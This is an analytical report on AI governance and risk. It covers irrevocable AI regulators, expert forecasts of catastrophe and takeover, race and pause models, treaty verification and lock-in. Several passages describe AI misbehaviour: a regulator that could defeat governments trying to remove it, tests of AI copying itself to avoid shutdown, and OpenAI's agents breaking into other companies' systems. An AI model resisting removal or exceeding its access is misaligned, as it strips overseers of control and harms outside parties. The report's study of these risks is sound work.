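They also leave open whose control counts. If the climate regulator ran on a company's model and accepted every correction from that company, the company or its home government could change the rules for all ten countries. The treaty would need to make the ten governments the overseers. They could keep their own copy of the model on computers they jointly control and require seven signatures for any update. The company might reasonably object that it could then no longer fix a dangerous flaw quickly.

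### Whether good rule matters more than self-rule

Some people would say that this overvalues control. Someone whose home floods every year may care more about whether the flooding stops than about who stops it. People already accept judges and central bankers whom they didn't elect. If an AI system reliably governed better than politicians, insisting on the right to dismiss it might lead to more deaths.

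This objection is strongest where people have no self-rule to lose. A citizen of a dictatorship might be freer under a decent AI regulator than under her own government. Some decisions are indeed better kept out of politicians' daily reach, which is why central banks are independent, but that supports the third version of the regulator. Supporters of the irrevocable version would have to show that its extra reliability is worth more than the chance to correct a mistake.

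Whether an irrevocable regulator is better than a repealable one depends on how much damage a bad one could do. Suppose an irrevocable regulator that works well is worth 6.5 a year to each country, slightly more than the 6 from a repealable one, because investors trust it. Suppose also that either kind has a 10% chance of turning out badly and doing harm worth *h* a year, and that governments need five years to repeal a bad one. Over fifty years, the irrevocable regulator has an expected value of 0.9 × 325 − 0.1 × 50*h*, and the repealable one 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 5*h*. The irrevocable one is better only if *h* is less than 5. A regulator that only wasted some money might stay below that, but one that controlled a country's energy supply could do far more harm. If it could also defeat any government that tried to remove it, the harm would have no obvious upper limit.

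The objection is also wrong to treat good rule and self-rule as separate, because self-rule is often a cause of good rule. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, and argued that this was because governments that face elections and a free press have a strong reason not to let people starve. An AI system that no longer had to answer to anyone would not face this pressure, so it would keep governing well only if its designers had got its aims right.

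Even perfect designers would have to decide what governing well means. People's views on this change, and they have often been glad that they did. An irrevocable authority with the values of 1800 might have kept slavery legal and denied women the vote, while meeting every standard of good government that its designers knew. People who can revoke the AI's authority may make worse mistakes than it would have, but they can also discover that they were wrong about what they wanted.

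## What forecasters estimate, and what their numbers measure

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity range from about 0.1% to about 50%. The range partly reflects real disagreement, but forecasters are also predicting different events over different periods.

### How the question changes the answer

Suppose that in 2100, AI systems run the economy and every government. People live long, comfortable lives but can't reverse any important decision. A forecast of permanent disempowerment would be right, but a forecast of human extinction would be wrong. A forecast of an AI takeover would be right only if AI systems had seized power, rather than gradually receiving it from people who found them useful.

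Many surveys combine these outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. A dictator with obedient AI, for example, might disempower everyone else. Mentioning loss of control probably made respondents think of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

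The word "similarly" is also open to interpretation because people disagree about whether a comfortable life without influence is as bad as extinction. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was considerably more likely and not necessarily bad.

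A narrow definition of catastrophe can exclude outcomes that many people fear. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues compared a group worried about AI with a group of sceptics. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive and a rich economy would not count. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For the question of whether more than 60% of humans would die within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

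Definitions also get lost when people repeat a number. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction, though his words could include much more than that.

### Estimates of catastrophe from 2020 to 2026

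In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with the wrong aims would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change would. He warned that such figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. *Superforecasting long-term risks and climate change* gives a 1% chance that climate change will be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100. That is ten times Ord's figure for climate change, but it includes cases where the direct cause is something else, such as a war that would not have happened without climate change.

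Carlsmith estimated a probability for each of his six premises about power-seeking AI and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070 (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Estimating each premise separately shows where people disagree, but modest differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. Someone who raised the two 40% premises to 60%, and the second 65% premise to 80%, would get 14%.

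The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether people with different views could persuade one another. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts and the rest superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Participants forecast individually, then debated in teams. Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that large disagreements remained at the end.

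The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now also runs monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, tracks the views of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the survey of May and June 2026.

| Forecasters | Event | Period | Estimate |
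|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% |
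| Tournament AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No date given | 5% |
| LEAP experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | 2% |

The estimates for groups are medians, which don't show how widely individual answers varied. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean was 16%, about three times the median, because some researchers gave very high numbers.

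The experts on the LEAP panel think smaller disasters are much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. A journalist could accurately quote either 62% or 2% as these experts' view of harm from AI.

None of these figures measures gradual disempowerment on its own. The closest is a forecast about democracy. If AI progresses rapidly, the median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. The forecast relies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which might not reflect voters' loss of influence if elections continued but the winners could change very little.

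### Capability forecasts and the revisions of November 2026

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability don't measure the chance of doom, though people often quote them as if they did. Very capable AI might stay under human control, and people might lose influence to systems that are far from superhuman.

The wording of the question affects these forecasts too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers put the chance at 50% by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

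One of LEAP's results had a similar problem. An early survey asked what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

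In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expected AGI much sooner. Their median in early September was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026).

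In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their forecast dates much closer. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

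All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline of the group, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

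Some of the new dates don't assume that progress keeps accelerating. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending developers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes. They often revise their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought forward, from late 2029 to mid-2028, Kokotajlo's date for AI that companies would value above all their human programmers.

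Some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

In a Toronto lecture that month, Paul Christiano warned about takeover as well as capability. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. People could survive such a takeover, but he thought it reasonably likely that many would die.

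In an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers don't slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a figure near 50% for takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

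Dividing 10% by a third does not show that superintelligence would lead to takeover about 30% of the time, because the one-third is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% allows for precautions. Without precautions, Christiano said, the risk over the next year would be significantly higher. He is unusually well informed, having led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, but these are still one person's judgements.

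### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether extended discussion would narrow the gap between worried experts and sceptical superforecasters, with 11 people on each side. All the worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

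By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly changed. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said arguments made during the project had not caused these small changes.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, so much of their disagreement about this century is about how quickly AI will change the world.

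The two groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group was more willing to trust arguments with many steps, and pointed out that more intelligent species have often been disastrous for others, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

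One reader of the study thought this last difference was unavoidable, because people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably too weak. This objection would be stronger if the forecasters had a better record on AI.

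Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said they would take demonstrations of harmful power-seeking more seriously than theory. People with their outlook therefore had some reason to worry more when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, although the incidents fell far short of a catastrophe.

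### What a good track record can show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions with the outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

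More recent forecasts were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one exception, a benchmark on which forecasters expected higher scores than models achieved.

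These errors weaken the sceptics' case about speed, but they are much weaker evidence on whether capable AI would be dangerous. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. A simple rule that always predicts no change would do well every year until the first catastrophe, and individual forecasters failed to beat it, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

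Forecasters are hard to judge on rare events. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts, and a century without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe this century a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%. If none happens, the first gave that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second gave it 90%. This favours the first person by a factor of only 1.11, so someone who had trusted the two equally would now have about 53% confidence in the first.

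### Who answers, and how independent they are

People who think AI could destroy humanity are more likely to work on preventing it, and therefore to attend meetings on existential risk and answer surveys there. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited their worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they earned the title by predicting events over short periods, when expecting little change is often correct.

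Averaging many forecasts removes most of the error if forecasters make independent mistakes, but it removes less if their mistakes are correlated, perhaps because they read the same reports. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 forecasts is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

The revisions of November 2026 probably have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes the new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Christiano as responses to METR's report, and adds that there are many sceptics. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest source of evidence. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If it is near the bottom of that range, several apparently separate forecasts are wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues also used a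 different kind of evidence from the same company, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated, which point to late 2027.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy and can update their forecasts almost immediately. However, the models are trained on much the same texts, so they may share errors, and there are no past AI catastrophes for them to learn from.

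### Forecasts of benefits for climate and government

Forecasts that AI will cut emissions or improve government seem to be rare. The LEAP panel's summer 2026 forecasts of AI's benefits covered disease, life expectancy, economic growth, life satisfaction and how much people value using AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists nothing on emissions or the quality of government. Stern and colleagues estimated how much AI could cut emissions if people adopted certain uses of it, but did not estimate the probability that people will adopt them.

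The LEAP survey of spring 2026 provides some indirect evidence. In it, 73% of experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at solving problems over the next twenty years, and 58% expected it to make them better at difficult decisions. Among the public, only 37% expected better decisions and 39% expected worse ones. These questions were about people's abilities, and the ten countries could all become better at reasoning while each still left the cuts to the others.

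The tournament gives a reason for caution about climate technology. Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Progress in software evidently doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in equipment that people have to build and pay for.

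### Why a high risk doesn't rule out a large benefit

Someone who puts the chance of disempowerment at 40% may still think AI will probably help greatly with climate change. Rapid AI progress could make both outcomes more likely. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. They also expect rapid progress to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000.

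As an example with invented numbers, suppose that rapid and slow AI progress are equally likely. With rapid progress, AI has an 85% chance of helping greatly with climate change and a 60% chance of permanently disempowering people. With slow progress, the chances are 45% and 20%. Suppose also that the two outcomes are independent at each rate of progress. The chance that AI does both is then 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.30. The same method gives the rest of the table.

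| | People keep control | People are disempowered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI helps greatly with climate change** | 35% | 30% | 65% |
| **AI does not help greatly** | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| **Total** | 60% | 40% | 100% |

In this table, AI helps with climate change in 75% of the cases where people are disempowered (30 out of 40) and in 58% of the cases where they keep control (35 out of 60). The percentages differ because disempowerment and AI's help are both more common when progress is rapid, not because disempowerment causes the help.

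The totals alone would not show how likely the two outcomes are to occur together. With the same 65% and 40%, the chance of both could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on how they are related. The chance that AI helps with climate change and people keep control could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. To estimate it, a survey would have to ask about the two outcomes together.

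## How strategists weigh speed, delay and the order of inventions

Some people who fear advanced AI still don't want to delay it as long as possible. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime, and so do problems that AI might solve. The best choice depends on how fast each risk changes, whether rivals would wait too, and which inventions arrive first.

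### Risks that build up and risks met once

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and builds up over time. The longer countries keep large nuclear arsenals, for example, the more likely someone is to use them. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and people face it only once. AI is perhaps the clearest example, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. People have a reason to end a state risk quickly, but for a step risk, good preparation matters more than speed.

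If advanced AI would end the other dangers once it was running safely, a delay of *T* years makes survival more likely when

(1 − later AI risk) × (1 − other risk per year)ᵀ > 1 − AI risk now.

Suppose twenty more years of research would lower the chance that AI destroys humanity from 10% to 5%. Building AI now gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If all other risks combined have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, waiting gives 0.95 × 0.999²⁰, or about 93%. If that chance is 0.5%, waiting gives 0.95 × 0.995²⁰, or about 86%, which is worse than building now. The two choices are equally good at about 0.27% a year.

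An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 10% over a century, and one of 0.5% to about 39%. Ord's estimates for all dangers except AI come to slightly less than 10% over a century, which favours waiting. Bostrom also judged the state risks low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to his book.

The answer depends just as much on what researchers do with the time. If twenty years lowered AI risk only to 9%, waiting would reduce the chance of survival to 89%, even if other risks were only 0.1% a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's model, a company can put all its computing power into safety research for a while, then develop AI no more than a year behind its original schedule. This lowers the chance of catastrophe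 from 75% to 8%, but only if safety research is productive enough. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the model shows how the quantities are related and doesn't forecast them.

Gan also counts AI itself as a source of state risk, because a dangerous model already in use can cause a catastrophe during a pause. The formula omits this risk, so it makes waiting look somewhat safer than it is.

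Climate change barely affects the result as a direct threat to survival, because Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century is only about 0.001% a year. It could matter more as a cause of war. If droughts and migration helped raise the total risk from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, waiting would give a little under 90%, and its advantage would disappear. But climate change would then have tripled all the other dangers combined, which seems unlikely.

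Climate change could also kill or impoverish many people without threatening humanity as a whole. The formula ignores these harms, and someone who gives them more weight might want AI's help sooner. But the uses of AI that Stern and colleagues studied, such as running power grids better, don't require superhuman AI, so governments could delay the most dangerous systems and still keep most of those savings.

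### Whose survival counts

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If we put 2.5% into the formula instead of 0.1%, a twenty-year delay cuts the average person's chance of living to see safe superintelligence from 90% to 57%.

Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 years on average, compared with the roughly 40 years they have left without superintelligence. Building it now would give people more expected years of life than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. He compares this to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. If superintelligence added only 20 years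 to each life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which included them, reached a very different result, because even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would cite the paper to argue for speed, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible one.

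Even on this view, Bostrom would move quickly only until AI matches people at most tasks. In many of his scenarios, he would then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Researchers could use that time to study the system they were about to deploy, and they could extend the pause if it kept failing safety tests. He expects each month of such a pause to add more safety than a month of delay today.

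Governments may accept more risk than is good for humanity. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that the best time to launch is when waiting another year would reduce AI risk only as much as it would add risk from other dangers. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year and other dangers add 0.1% a year, the best time is when AI risk is about 1%. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would apply the same rule to its own survival and launch when AI risk was about 9%.

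Publishing a new safety technique can therefore backfire. If the technique lowers AI risk from 20% to 8%, this government may launch immediately, when it might otherwise have waited long enough for others to agree on a safer plan.

### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

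A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

In the simplest version, there are *n* teams, each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*, and no team knows even its own skill. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*m*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *s* × *e* × *d*/*m*. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail in those races, so it loses *d*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = *m*/(*n* × *e*), or take full precautions if *m*/(*n* × *e*) is 1 or more.

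The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *m* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility make a disaster more likely in all these cases. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of where the teams stand. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation.

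Inspections need not be dangerous, because inspectors can report that a data centre is idle without revealing how good its owner's models are. Rivals would then know that the owner was keeping an agreement, but not how close the race was.

The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some don't, because customers also want AI that does what they ask. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as ways out of the race.

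### AI restraint compared with climate policy

The parties to an agreement to slow AI down would face the same temptation as the parties to an agreement to cut emissions, but the two problems are otherwise quite different.

| | Cutting emissions | Holding back AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to agree** | Nearly 200 countries | At first, perhaps two governments and a few companies |
| **What a cheat gains** | Cheaper energy | Possibly a lasting military and economic lead |
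| **What inspectors can check** | Fuel use, power plants and forests | Chips and data centres, but hardly any improvements in software |
| **How fast cheating does damage** | Over decades | Possibly within months |

The small number of participants makes AI restraint easier to agree on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the US government may have someone to negotiate with. Self-interest also favors restraint more than it does with climate change. In an example with ten countries, each suffers only a tenth of the harm from its own emissions. A country whose AI escaped control would suffer along with everyone else, so leaders who thought an escape likely would have reason to stop even if nobody else did.

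Verification is harder for software than it was for weapons in earlier arms control. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord recalled that negotiators realized they could saw weapons in half in view of the other side's spy planes. Deleting software in front of an inspector wouldn't prove it was gone, because a hidden copy works as well as the original.

Large clusters of chips are easier to find than small ones, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to violate a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a treaty that began by monitoring clusters of 100,000 chips would have to monitor clusters as small as about 1,200 after four years. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better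 algorithms, which would mean monitoring researchers as well as chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how long a pause between two countries could last. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other responds too late, but 1 if it is caught in time. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating yields 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors can therefore deter a rational government even if they miss about two-thirds of cheating. But at that detection rate, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time.

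Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which gives inspectors less time. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspectors would then have to work twice as hard to have the same chance of catching it. The cost of monitoring keeps rising until it exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose most of these numbers for illustration, and different ones would give different dates.

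An AI pause becomes harder to keep each month, whereas the cuts required by climate agreements become easier as clean energy gets cheaper. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as a pause could last in Gan's example without cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

### The slowdown disputes of 2026

Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare, which quotes the company's essay, notes that this would mean halting work on Anthropic's most profitable products. As with the ten countries' contract, Anthropic gives up nothing unless its rivals accept the offer.

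Companies that try to arrange such a slowdown may also break the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

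The subscribers argue that antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and that an agreed slowdown would do exactly what the law forbids, even if it also protected everyone from a catastrophe. A waiver could let companies coordinate on safety, but they might also use it to protect their profits. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

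A law that slowed every company down would avoid this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with each other. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses him of spreading fears that "conveniently crush his competition". Strict rules might well favour a large company that can afford to follow them, but that isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

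In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it doesn't pause AI development, because the company can still use the model to build a stronger one. It would also give a few people much better AI than anyone else has, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

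The form of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind is for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but one that exempted national security might push AI research into the military. An international ban could close that loophole, but it would need a powerful enforcement system that might remain after it was no longer needed.

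A pause can also cause problems later. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains larger models, developers could suddenly train much more capable ones when the pause ends. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another one when it would do more good.

### Building protection first

Societies can also try to change the order in which inventions arrive. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an ancient example from China's Warring States period. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and also spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

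The modern version would speed up the development of defences against engineered diseases, software that is harder to hack, and ways to check what AI systems are doing. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, adds tools that help people forecast, negotiate and keep agreements. Forethought thinks AI available soon could power many of these tools.

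Such tools could change the result of the survival formula. When other risks are 0.5% a year, a twenty-year delay that halves AI risk lowers the overall chance of survival. If better tools let researchers halve it in five years, survival becomes 0.95 × 0.995⁵, or about 93%, compared with 90% for building AI immediately. Someone who rejects a long pause could therefore support a short one with a lot of preparation.

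However, the tools may come too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological change into a decade. At that pace, fifty years' worth of inventions would arrive during a five-year treaty negotiation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Even a verification system that worked perfectly in the laboratory might need years of testing before two rival armies trusted it.

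Protective tools can also speed up the rest of AI development. Developers use human feedback to train AI systems to behave as people want. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that this method has arguably been crucial in making AI reliable enough to sell, so safety research may have helped start the race it was meant to make safer. Similarly, a good AI negotiator would need little change to become a good AI salesman.

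These objections are weaker for tools with few other uses. A seal that shows whether someone has opened a chip would help inspectors a lot but do little to improve the next AI model. Better general reasoning would also help inspectors, but it would help AI developers even more. Funders can't predict every use of an invention, but they can usually tell cases like these apart. They can start with tools that take years to test.

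### Lock-in

AI could make one set of rules or values last for an extremely long time. This is called lock-in, and it would leave little chance to correct a bad decision about AI. In an interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that a global surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential risk, even if everyone survived.

Past regimes have changed because rulers died, successors had different ideas, officials disobeyed, or rebels and foreign armies won. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. An institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places and repair any copy that became corrupted. AI systems that shared those goals could apply them to new situations, do the work of officials and soldiers, and replace any system that started to drift from them. Such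 an institution might last for millions of years or more if no outside power could defeat it.

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If AI lowered the annual chance of falling to 0.001%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years.

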